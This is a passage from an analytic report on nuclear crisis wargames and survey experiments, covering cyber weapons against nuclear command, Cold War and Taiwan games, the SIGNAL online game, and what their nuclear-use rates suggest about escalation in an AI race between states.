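*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger game that varied a capability closer to a decisive advantage. Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 players took part in 115 teams. The game tested whether cyber threats to nuclear command and control would lead to nuclear use. Many scholars had predicted that a state that feared losing control of its missiles would be tempted to fire them first.

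About 71 percent of the players were American. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, 18 percent were students or at the start of their careers, and 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. The researchers ran the game at American universities, the Naval War College, and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and with naval officers in Norway and Argentina. They also ran a session in Bangkok after a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts, and a former head of state played the online version.

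Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor, Other State, stirs up a revolt in a border region, takes over the region and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a response to each scenario on a form with sixteen possible actions, including a nuclear alert and a nuclear attack. Nobody played Other State, and no adjudicator decided what the responses achieved.

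The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions, which varied whether the team had a secret cyber weapon that could stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons and whether Other State had such a weapon against the team. The descriptions of the two weapons were almost identical. Each would probably work, but for an unknown length of time, and the victim might eventually find out who was responsible.

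| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| A cyber weapon only | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| A weakness only | 28% of 30 teams | none of 23 teams |
| Neither | 28% of 28 teams | none of 24 teams |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the percentages in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* correspond to about eight teams that did, and every one of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the 50 teams that had it is

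C(50, 8) / C(97, 8) ≈ 0.4 percent,

where C(*n*, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight teams from *n*. So the link between the cyber weapon and nuclear use is unlikely to be luck. The table can't settle whether a weakness of their own made teams with the weapon more careful, because the gap between five teams and three is well within chance.

The effect on alerts is less certain. In the first scenario, teams with the weapon were about 11 percentage points more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert, but a gap that size would appear by chance in roughly one experiment in five. In the second scenario, almost 90 percent of teams with the weapon chose an alert, compared with a little over 70 percent of those without it, a figure implied by the 81 percent rate for all teams. By then alerts were so common that a rival who saw one would have learned mainly that the crisis was serious, and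 little about whether the team was close to nuclear use.

### Why the attackers were confident

Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence. Players with the cyber weapon tended to believe it would work, although its description included many warnings about uncertainty. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that had only the weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had a weakness. More than 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Some of the teams with a weakness planned to patch it, despite being briefed that nobody knew how to fix it.

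The most common reason for using the cyber weapon was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, and another 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Only four did not include it. One team planned to switch off Other State's nuclear command, bomb its nuclear weapons, retake the lost territory and then demand surrender.

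Some players chose the cyber weapon because they thought it was less escalatory than bombing. It was covert and killed nobody directly. But a government whose nuclear command system fails in the middle of an invasion has good reason to suspect that an attack on its missiles is next, and in 19 of these plans it would have been right. The teams' own alerts would have added to this suspicion. At least one team wanted an alert to make its forces harder to destroy and told its commanders not to use them, but Other State would have seen only the alert.

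The teams with only a weakness behaved very differently from what the theory of preemption predicts. None of them used nuclear weapons, and they were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario. In the surveys, 60 percent of their players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second agreed that the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some players doubted that their weapons would work. This restraint is less reassuring than moral reluctance, because it might disappear as soon as players learned that the system was fixed.

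The sample of 23 teams is also small. By the formula for repeated games given earlier, zero nuclear use among 23 teams is compatible with a true rate as high as 12 percent. For all 47 teams without the cyber weapon, the upper limit is about 6 percent.

### Commanders and machines with permission to launch

Teams with a weakness looked for other ways to protect their ability to retaliate, and many decided to give up some control over their nuclear weapons. Some delegated launch authority to lower-ranking commanders, and others wanted to automate the launch. Delegation wasn't one of the sixteen actions on the form, so the researchers found these decisions in the teams' written plans and give examples instead of a rate for each condition.

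In the first scenario, one team told its lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. The team planned to tell Other State about the order, which makes the order a nuclear signal as well as a precaution. Another team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. To carry out the second threat, a computer would need a definition of losing a war.

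These plans were never played against each other. If they had been, a team that used its cyber weapon might have been attacking a country whose commanders had orders to respond with nuclear weapons. The attacker would have expected a quiet and fairly safe operation, and the defender would have considered its order a deterrent. If the attacker heard about the order too late or didn't believe it, two governments that both wanted to avoid nuclear war could have started one. The one-sided design made the comparison between conditions cleaner, but it left out the interaction in which the two effects would have been most dangerous.

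The design also gave each team only one move per scenario. Schneider and colleagues worried that this might encourage rash decisions. But many plans contained conditions, such as what the team would do if Other State did something else first, and some teams saved the cyber weapon for later. Team discussions could also restrain individuals. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal.

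### From a cyber advantage to an AI lead

An AI lead might produce something like the cyber weapon, which gives one side a secret advantage over an otherwise equal rival and seems to offer a way around the rival's second-strike capability. In the simple inequality for a preventive attack, such a weapon lowers q, the added risk of nuclear war, because a leader who expects the rival's missiles not to launch sees less risk in attacking.

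This shifts some of the concern from the trailing state to the leader. In Intelligence Rising the attacker was often the runner-up, but in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* the teams with an advantage were the aggressive ones. A state with an AI lead might likewise trust a new capability too much, and a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, might give it a reason to try it.

But the comparison fails for the trailing state, because an AI lead and a cyber weapon change differently over time. The leader in AI usually expects its lead to grow and so has a reason to wait, while a state with a cyber weapon has a reason to use it now, since it may stop working as soon as the other side finds the flaw. The trailing state in an AI race expects its position to get worse every month, but teams with a weakness in the game were not told that it was growing. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that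 a government losing an AI race would be patient, because the game left out the time pressure that might make such a government attack.

An AI lead would also affect far more than nuclear command. The disarming strike described as possible in AI Frontiers would depend on a broad advantage in technology and industry, which a rival could not undo by patching software. Schneider and colleagues kept the two countries equal in everything except the cyber weapons, but asked players how their plans would have changed against a stronger or weaker opponent. In the first scenario, most responses suggested that an imbalance would increase the incentives for a conventional attack, and in both scenarios at least 40 percent said they would have done more in cyberspace. These answers are hypothetical because nobody played the unequal version, but they suggest that a general lead could make cyberattacks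 on a nuclear rival more likely.

The weapon in the game was also deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues call it a worst case that would be unlikely unless a state ran its nuclear forces through a highly centralized system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article, argues that the feasibility of a cyberattack on nuclear command depends on the structure of the network. Central hubs make a network efficient but also give an attacker a valuable target. If a state has several independent ways to send a launch order, a rival with better AI may find no single flaw that would block them all. The game can't show how likely AI is to provide such a weapon, only what people do when they believe they have one.

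*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. The teams that automated their launch systems after learning of a weakness fit this prediction. A trailing state that had lost confidence in its submarines might also automate its launch systems, long before it considered an attack.

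### Newer experiments

The teams that announced automatic retaliation assumed that the announcement would impress Other State. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested a similar assumption with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if NATO forces intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. Half were told that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. The other half were told that an AI system would launch automatically and that Western intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

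In the first study, with 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic, and the share who strongly opposed intervening rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported intervening. Later studies with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament also gave some support to the idea that automation makes a nuclear threat more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence across the three studies as somewhat inconsistent.

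The experiment varied who controlled the launch, and neither side had an AI lead. Respondents also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real government would find hard to prove. Still, the result suggests that a state losing ground might automate its nuclear forces because the danger of automation helps make its threats persuasive.

The study of members of Parliament also used a method that could help with the shortage of senior wargame players. Each politician read both versions of the scenario, in random order, so Schwartz and Horowitz could compare each person's two answers. If those answers correlate at 0.5, this design halves the margin of error compared with splitting the same people into two groups. With 117 people, the smallest reliably detectable effect falls from about 0.52 to 0.26 standard deviations. However, people who see both versions may guess what the researchers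 are looking for. This would be a bigger problem in a three-hour wargame, where players also learn from the first round and may be tired by the second.

Peter Rautenbach, a doctoral researcher at the University of Leicester, wants researchers to use experimental wargames to study AI that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis. Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that simpler rules would let researchers run such games dozens or even hundreds of times, with and without an AI adviser. According to his European Leadership Network profile, he uses this method in his own research. The method should help explain how AI advice affects decisions, which is a different question from how players respond to a rival with better AI.

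No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an AI lead to one side of a nuclear crisis, perhaps because it would need so many players. Suppose that 5 percent of teams use nuclear weapons when the two sides have equal AI, and that a rival's lead doubles this to 10 percent. An experiment would need about 435 teams in each condition, or more than 4,000 people in total in teams of five, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If the lead instead raised the share of teams that go on nuclear alert from 30 to 50 percent, about 93 teams in each condition would be enough. A project somewhat larger than Schneider's could recruit that many, especially online. A third condition, in which the rival's lead is the same size but has stopped growing, would show whether players react to being behind or to the fear of falling further behind.

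## Nuclear use in wargames that are not about AI

American officials and scholars have played games about nuclear crises since the 1950s, and the records give a rough standard for judging the AI games. Nuclear use in a few of the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising would be more alarming if players rarely used nuclear weapons in other games. However, the rate varies widely across those games. Senior officials in the older games mostly avoided using nuclear weapons, while in a recent series about Taiwan, nuclear weapons exploded in ten of 15 games.

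### Why Cold War officials held back

The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 American political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972. The players included senior political and military leaders, and some players also handled real nuclear crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said the crisis showed how realistic Thomas Schelling's games were. Schelling had run games about Berlin the year before, and the organizers had trouble getting a fight started in them.

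The games are unusually good evidence of motives because the players explained their decisions afterward and their explanations were recorded. Governments rarely release such discussions from real crises. Pauly (2018) concludes in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* that players refrained from nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

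Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarizes Pauly's counts of the reasons players gave for nuclear restraint. Players talked about retaliation or escalation in twelve games, a lack of military need in nine, and reputation in eight. They raised ethics in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Some games included several of these reasons. Fear of retaliation was the only reason in five games, and lack of military need was the only one in a 1964 game called SIGMA I, but ethics was never the only reason. Ludvik doesn't say how many games included nuclear use, so these figures don't show how common restraint was.

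The wargame DETEX was designed to make small tactical nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American players could not see how using them would deter further attacks. In EPSILON, played in 1972, neither the officers nor the civilians saw a real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. None of them would promise that the war wouldn't escalate after nuclear use, or that the country would achieve anything worthwhile if it did.

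Ludvik thinks about a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable. For example, Pauly counted the EPSILON discussion as fear of retaliation, although the players also said the weapons had no military use. Another problem is that the study describes some scenarios in only a few words. The first game in the set was about a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the American team did not use nuclear weapons.

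Pauly's most striking result is that officials rarely made moral arguments, which Ludvik counts as evidence against a strong nuclear taboo among policymakers. But the officials may have kept moral objections to themselves because they thought a Pentagon audience wanted practical ones. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 study of RAND's games in the 1950s, makes a similar argument. Many of RAND's players had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few took nuclear war lightly. Its mathematicians were quick to launch in their games, while its social scientists held back.

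The concern about reputation also depends partly on morality. Using a nuclear weapon damages a government's reputation only if other people find the act repugnant, so an official with no moral objections could still be responding to a taboo that others hold. But if a researcher can read a hidden moral objection into any practical argument, no record could be evidence against the taboo. The counts support only the narrower conclusion that officials who wanted to persuade their colleagues usually talked about consequences.

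This matters for an AI race because practical restraint, unlike a moral objection, depends on circumstances. An official who holds back for fear of retaliation may stop holding back if AI seems to offer a way to block it, as the teams with a secret cyber weapon did in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

### Proud Prophet and a Russian strike on NATO

Some American officials did cross the nuclear threshold in games. In June 1983, the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, which used real American war plans to simulate a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part secretly. The game tested the idea that limited nuclear strikes could persuade Soviet leaders to stop fighting. In the game, the Soviet side kept fighting, and the war ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. Paul Bracken, a nuclear strategy scholar,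 later wrote that half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges and that at least as many would have died afterward from radiation and starvation.

A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money discusses an account of an earlier stage of the 1983 game. The two sides had taken care to spare the continental United States and European Russia, and most of the fighting was still "tactical", but more people had already died than in the Second World War. Neither side would consider surrender, and the players had become genuinely angry with each other. The post points out that nuclear strategy assumes rational leaders, and that real leaders would have more reason to be angry than the players did and less information about the damage.

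Proud Prophet was a single game, though, and this particular Soviet team may have been unusually stubborn.

Two wargames near the end of Barack Obama's presidency, described in Fred Kaplan's 2020 book *The Bomb*, show how much the result can depend on who plays. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic country, starts to lose to NATO, and fires a low-yield nuclear weapon to make NATO stop. The National Security Council's deputies, the officials just below cabinet rank, played first. Colin Kahl, Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued that the United States could turn the whole world against Russia if it did not respond with nuclear weapons. The group decided to continue the war with conventional weapons and isolate Russia diplomatically.

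The cabinet-level officials then played the same scenario and chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, the defense secretary, was among those who thought America's allies would otherwise lose faith in its protection. But the group struggled to find a target. A strike on Russia might bring retaliation against the United States, and a strike on Russian troops in the Baltics would kill the people NATO was defending. They settled on Belarus, a Russian ally that had taken no part in the attack.

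Both groups worked for the same president and had access to the same experts. One game per group is too few to show whether rank, personality or the order of the speakers caused the difference. Two researchers who each watched a different game might have confidently reached opposite conclusions about what the American government would do. In both games, the organizers rather than the players decided that Russia would use a nuclear weapon first, so the games show how officials respond to nuclear use but provide little evidence about what would make them start it.

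### Fifteen invasions of Taiwan

*Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) provides the best record of players choosing nuclear first use. It reports on 15 games that CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in 2024 about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players came from government, the military, think tanks and universities, and about a third were senior, such as generals, admirals and former assistant secretaries of defense. They formed Chinese, American and Japanese teams. Each turn covered three and a half days, which suits nuclear crises much better than the two-year turns of Intelligence Rising.

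The players acted as military commanders in the region. They controlled their conventional forces, but had to ask their political leaders for permission to change the readiness of nuclear forces, use nuclear weapons or accept a ceasefire. The organizers played those leaders and approved every request, without telling the players they would. They did this to see as many examples of nuclear escalation as possible. The organizers varied whether American forces could attack mainland China and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. They used rules based on military research to decide the results of battles.

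China usually did well at first. But its landing ships were vulnerable, and after three to five weeks they could no longer bring enough supplies to the troops on Taiwan. Twelve of the 15 China teams came to expect defeat. They could accept a bad settlement, fight on and probably lose, or use nuclear weapons. Seven of them used nuclear weapons, a choice Cancian calls gambling for resurrection. The players feared that pictures of tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers marching into captivity could bring down the Communist Party.

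An American team used nuclear weapons first in one other game. There were also high-altitude detonations, meant to disable electronics without directly killing anyone, by three China teams. One of these teams later used nuclear weapons against targets on the ground as well, so it is already among the seven. The eight games with destructive nuclear use ended very differently from the other seven:

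| How the game ended | No destructive nuclear use | Destructive nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| China withdrew under a face-saving ceasefire | 5 | 0 |
| China kept an enclave on Taiwan | 1 | 4 |
| China lost its forces on Taiwan, but Taiwan agreed not to seek independence | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic nuclear exchange | 0 | 3 |
| No settlement | 1 | 0 |

For the seven China teams that gambled, the results were three enclaves, one defeat and three strategic exchanges. These odds give a rough idea of how desperate a government would have to be to take the gamble. Let W be the loss from a failed invasion and N the loss from a strategic exchange, and count an enclave as no loss at all. Gambling is then better than giving up if

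(3/7) × N + (1/7) × W < W,

which simplifies to N < 2W. The gamble makes sense only for leaders who think that losing Taiwan is more than half as bad as a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Seven games are far too few to estimate these odds well, and the players had no such figures. But the calculation shows how much weight the China teams put on the survival of the regime, or how badly they misjudged the risk.

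The teams' discussions are better evidence than the game counts for a link between defeat and nuclear use, because they centered on the failing invasion and its consequences for the party. All seven gambles occurred in the twelve games where China was losing, but this would happen by chance about 12 percent of the time (C(12, 7) / C(15, 7)) even if defeat made no difference.

### From one weapon to a strategic exchange

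China teams mostly aimed their first nuclear attacks at Taiwanese ground forces, which they considered the most useful target unlikely to bring American retaliation. They never began with American cities or nuclear forces. A typical attack destroyed about 18 of Taiwan's 120 battalions, roughly as many as Taiwan had already lost in the conventional fighting. Civilian deaths ranged from about 80,000 to 350,000, far more than total military deaths, even though almost all the weapons were aimed at military targets outside cities.

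In one game, a China team used a single low-yield nuclear weapon against the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei, killing about 80,000 people. The American team tried to continue the war conventionally. China then threatened Japan with nuclear attack, aiming to get results without another detonation. The threat helped turn tactical use into strategic use, because the Americans answered it with strikes on Chinese cities to show resolve, which led to a general exchange.

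The outcome depended heavily on the response to first use. Each time an American team hit Chinese cities, or military sites inside them, the game ended in a strategic exchange. Two American teams withdrew and left China with an enclave. Another tried to destroy China's nuclear forces, but enough missiles survived for China to hit the United States and still get an enclave. The best result for the United States came when a team used nuclear weapons against the Chinese troops on Taiwan. Matthew Cancian, one of the study's designers, writes for the Arms Control Association that eight warheads were enough. Even then, the China team almost launched more nuclear weapons, and held back only when the Americans promised not to recognize Taiwan's independence.

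The American team that used nuclear weapons first did so because it mistakenly believed it was close to defeat. In a typical game, the United States and Japan lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, including two aircraft carriers, in the first week. Several American teams took these losses as a sign of defeat, although the adjudicators expected them to recover. The team that struck first launched more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, expecting China to give up because any retaliation would be suicidal. The attack would have killed at least ten million people immediately. China retaliated, causing several million casualties in the United States, and ended up with an enclave on Taiwan.

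### What did not trigger nuclear use

No China team seriously considered using nuclear weapons in response to conventional attacks on mainland China, the accidental sinking of its missile submarines or damage to its command systems. In one game, the Americans deliberately attacked Chinese missile submarines, bombers, nuclear command systems and even leadership targets with conventional weapons. The China team, which later bombed Taipei, took this calmly because it could still destroy many American cities.

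The larger American arsenal didn't deter the China teams either. As long as they had a secure second strike, they expected the Americans to avoid a strategic war. Low-yield weapons made only a modest difference. China teams used nuclear weapons first in five games without low-yield weapons and in four games with them, if the high-altitude detonations are included.

Nuclear use had a different trigger in one of the two exercises that CNAS (2023) ran about a war over Taiwan. The China team hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on the Chinese mainland. In both exercises, the China team made nuclear threats at the start of the war to keep the United States out. One case is not enough to overturn the results of 15 games, but it is a reason not to assume that conventional attacks on China are safe.

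Nuclear signals were common in the CSIS and MIT games even when nobody used a nuclear weapon. China keeps many of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Under the game's assumptions, the full process of moving and attaching them would take about a month and be impossible to hide. Most China teams started this process, which worried the US teams. Two China teams left their warheads in storage to show that they did not intend to use them, though one later detonated a nuclear weapon at high altitude when its invasion was failing.

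### Who was supposed to refuse?

The CSIS and MIT series can't show how likely nuclear use would be in a real war, as Cancian stresses. The organizers told players to judge nuclear weapons by their military value and leave political and moral questions to their national leaders. They also told players to win without nuclear weapons if possible, but warned that failure would have national and personal consequences. A player could therefore recommend a nuclear attack expecting someone more senior to weigh its morality, but nobody in the game would. In a real government, a president or party leader could refuse.

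Many players still objected to nuclear use, some because they wanted to preserve the taboo. Several China specialists thought Chinese leaders would find it unthinkable to use nuclear weapons against people on Taiwan, whom they regard as compatriots. But only about a quarter of the people playing China were experts on the country, and half the China teams had none. More experts might have meant fewer nuclear attacks, although the experts disagreed about what Beijing would do if the Communist Party's survival seemed to be at stake.

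The absence of political leaders also makes these games hard to compare with Pauly's. His players often acted as policymakers and had to consider allies, voters and their own reputations, while the Taiwan players were commanders with a failing operation and a list of targets. If the organizers had rejected half the requests, there would have been fewer nuclear attacks, and players who expected a refusal might have made more requests. *Politically Unthinkable* argues more generally that scenarios for nuclear use leave out political factors visible in real crises between nuclear states.

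### When the organizers start the nuclear war

In many games, an opponent uses nuclear weapons because the script requires it. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2026, describes an exercise designed to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into a war. Fifteen players advised the two countries' leaders. The report concluded that such a war would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, especially on the American side, and that the two sides could avoid a large strategic exchange. That is more optimistic than the CSIS and MIT series, in which three of the eight games with destructive nuclear use ended in a strategic exchange. But the exercise was run only once, and because its design introduced nuclear escalation, it can't show whether the players would have started it.

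Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a workshop game in February 2026 with three wars at once. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, in which Russia invades a Baltic country and uses four nuclear weapons when the war goes badly. North Korea secretly uses biological weapons and later sets off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, and China prepares to invade Taiwan.

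Before the workshop, participants played the game individually as the United States, with AI programs playing the other countries. They completed 106 runs. After the Russian nuclear attack, the players could escalate, de-escalate, continue the war at the same level or end it. Half chose to escalate, and they clearly preferred conventional weapons. In the later rounds, players usually preferred to continue at the same level, although they had little hope it would work. The AI programs also mostly kept the wars going at the same level, and those playing America's enemies rarely escalated.

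Workshop participants had the same argument as Obama's two groups of officials. They wanted a response that would "sober but not enrage" Russia, but disagreed about which response would do that. Some wanted conventional strikes deep inside Russia, while others insisted on nuclear weapons for their symbolic value. The people playing Japan expected a roughly proportional nuclear response. Several participants also worried that France, whose aircraft carrier Russia had sunk, would retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

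Buchanan and colleagues write that America's purely conventional response in Europe directly encouraged its enemies to take more risks in Asia. Later in the game, China invaded Taiwan and sank an American carrier with nuclear weapons. One passage describes the attack as a decision by the experts playing China, but another describes it as part of the situation players faced when the last round began. The attack would be important evidence that restraint can invite nuclear use if the experts chose it freely, but if the organizers wrote it into the scenario, it shows only that the organizers thought restraint would look weak.

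### An exchange of alerts, move by move

*After-Action Report* (Valle, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a rare step-by-step record of nuclear signaling. It describes an April 27, 2024 test of Ba's Maze, a student-run game at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. One team played the US National Security Council and another played China's Central Military Commission. The report doesn't identify the players.

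| Move | Main events | American alert | Chinese nuclear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese and Philippine fishing boats clash. American special forces support a raid that kills four Chinese advisers. | DEFCON 4 | None reported |
| 2 | China launches a cyberattack on American spy satellites. Submarines ping each other with sonar, and Chinese fighters intercept American planes. | DEFCON 3; bombers go to Guam | Higher nuclear alert |
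| 3 | China destroys a satellite. The United States blockades shipping to China through the Strait of Malacca. | DEFCON 2 | Threat to use nuclear weapons |
| 4 | A nuclear torpedo hits an American carrier and kills 5,000 sailors. | DEFCON 1 | Mobile missile launchers disperse, and the Americans lose track of them |

In the second move, each side responded to the other's last action. The Americans sent surveillance planes to replace the lost satellites, the Chinese intercepted the planes, the Americans sent bombers to Guam, and the Chinese raised their nuclear alert. No single step was very large, and most had a defensive purpose. But the crisis had started with fishing boats, and now both governments had nuclear forces on alert.

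The players' escalation is weaker evidence because the organizers pushed them toward it. The scenario was meant to end in a nuclear confrontation, and the organizers listened to the teams and sent them new events to encourage escalation. The American players resisted each increase in the alert level, mainly because they feared a nuclear exchange, and gave in only when they saw no other option. When the organizers suggested a nuclear strike to the Chinese team, it sent aircraft carriers instead, and some of its members doubted that China had really fired the torpedo. The teams had no time to talk to each other, so neither could explain an alert or offer a way out. The students who designed the game acknowledged that this structure had discouraged players who wanted to de-escalate.

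Players in Ba's Maze were told that AI would be part of the game, but they had no working AI tool. Everybody dismissed the advice presented as coming from their own AI, but the belief that China's AI was "advanced" seriously influenced the American team's decisions. Valle and colleagues don't say whether it made the Americans more cautious or more aggressive. The CSIS experiment with 29 players can't answer this, because the rival never had an AI lead.

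### Is losing an AI race like losing a war?

In most of these games, nuclear use follows conventional defeat. In the CSIS and MIT series, players who were losing, or thought they were, decided to use nuclear weapons, while in the Obama and Livermore games the organizers decided that a losing Russia would use them. The scripted cases show that experts find it believable that a losing side would use nuclear weapons, but they shouldn't count as further evidence that it would.

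Prompting by organizers was often not enough to make players use nuclear weapons. Players in DETEX and Ba's Maze refused when the designers tried to tempt them. Nuclear use may require both a desperate situation and a process that makes it easy, such as a request that nobody will turn down. A fixed time limit may explain some of the late attacks in Intelligence Rising, but it is a less likely cause of nuclear use in the Taiwan games, because the teams were meant to play until they reached a settlement or a general nuclear exchange.

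A government losing an AI race resembles the losing China teams in some ways. It may expect its position to get worse every week, and its leaders may believe their regime won't survive. It may also misjudge its situation, like the American team that panicked after a week of heavy losses. Advisers could find such a mistake harder to correct than one about naval losses.

The China teams attacked troops on Taiwan because this could change the battle without hitting the American homeland, but an AI race offers no similar target. The rival's data centers are mostly on its own territory, often near cities, and the China teams avoided such targets in their first nuclear attacks because they expected massive retaliation. A nuclear strike elsewhere would show resolve but leave the rival's AI project running. The trailing government also has no army about to surrender, so it is under less pressure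 to act at once.

China teams calmly accepted conventional attacks on their territory because they trusted their second strike, so their calm is weak evidence that bombing a data center would not lead to nuclear war. The designers had assumed that neither side had a secret weapon that could disarm the other, and Matthew Cancian allows that an extraordinary penetration of China's command networks could change the outcome. A government that feared its rival's AI had penetrated its networks in this way might see an attack on its data centers or radars as the start of a disarming strike.

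The resemblance is closest when an AI lead causes a battlefield defeat. That happened in the Berkeley game, where China accepted peace. In the CSIS and MIT series, five of the twelve China teams facing defeat also decided against destructive nuclear use. The other seven are a reason to take seriously James Acton's warning that a sudden, AI-driven defeat could push China toward nuclear weapons. Those teams had weeks to watch their invasion fail and exchange ceasefire offers. If AI helped one side win a war in days, there might be no time to offer the losing side a way out.

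## How reluctance differs between experts, students and the public

Generals are harder to recruit for a wargame than people online, and researchers disagree about whether the choices of online players reveal anything about those generals would make. In 2018 a group from the University of California, Berkeley, and American nuclear weapons laboratories described plans for an online game about nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, RAND scholars objected that the players had to be experts in geopolitics. Andrew Reddie, one of the game's researchers, replied that the scholars might be right, but that this was "a testable theory" and they had no data for it.

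A proper test would give experts, students and the public the same decision under the same conditions. No study has quite done this for nuclear first use in a wargame, but several come close enough to be useful.

### A nuclear game open to anyone

The Berkeley game is the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, or SIGNAL. Three players run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. All three have conventional forces, and Green and Purple also have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, the players earn points by building towns and bases, controlling resources such as oil and food, and keeping their own territory.

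Each round starts with signaling. A player can put up to 12 tokens on hexagons where they might act, and up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether the action is nuclear, conventional or construction, but not the exact action or where it will happen. Laying down a card costs money even if the player never uses it, which makes it a more serious signal than a message in the chat window. A player who uses all 12 tokens must be bluffing with some of them, because they can play only eight cards. The players then take turns carrying out their actions. The results follow fixed rules, so the game doesn't need an adjudicator.

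SIGNAL's rules don't penalize nuclear use. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, explain that a built-in penalty would have discouraged the behavior they wanted to study. A nuclear attack costs about as much as other military actions, and an ordinary nuclear weapon destroys six hexagons for the rest of the game. The other players choose whether to retaliate or form an alliance against the attacker.

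Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analyzed 425 online games. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys a single hexagon and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables infrastructure. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether smaller weapons make nuclear war more likely, and the experiment was meant to provide some evidence.

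Reddie and Goldblum report regression coefficients instead of counts, but the counts follow from them. In games without the smaller weapons, the log odds of nuclear use were 0.981, so the rate was

1 / (1 + e^−0.981) ≈ 0.727,

or 152 of 209 games. With the smaller weapons it was 158 of 216, which is also about 73 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +9 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

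Players crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly three quarters of the games, compared with eight of the 97 teams that completed the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Players knew when the game would end, but that explains only a little of the high rate. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, players had still used nuclear weapons in about 269 games, or 63 percent. Of the 156 games that were still non-nuclear, 41 (26 percent) saw nuclear use in the last round. If all the games lasted five rounds, the average for each earlier round was about 22 percent of the games still non-nuclear. Games that stayed non-nuclear until the last round probably had calmer players, which could hide part of a last-round effect. Even so, most games that went nuclear did so earlier, when opponents could still retaliate.

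### Who fired first in SIGNAL

SIGNAL's designers recruited military and national security personnel, graduate students and undergraduates. For the online version, they also recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and let anyone who found the website play. The first round of data collection produced 447 online games and 32 games of the board version.

The board and online versions of the game don't allow a clean comparison between experts and the public because too much else differed. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) lists the board game for knowledgeable and expert players, the online game for anyone, and a facilitated tabletop version for elites. The board game took four hours and was played face to face, while the online game took one hour and was anonymous. If officers at the board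 had been more restrained than strangers online, nobody could tell whether the cause was their training or the presence of other players.

The online games do allow a comparison between individuals, because every player first answered questions about their background. About 36 percent of the nuclear-armed players were the first to use a nuclear weapon in their game. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had odds of first use about 26 percent lower than the rest, which would reduce a rate of 36 percent to about 30 percent, but this difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Work experience in national security made no visible difference to first use, though the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 30 percent lower to 60 percent higher.

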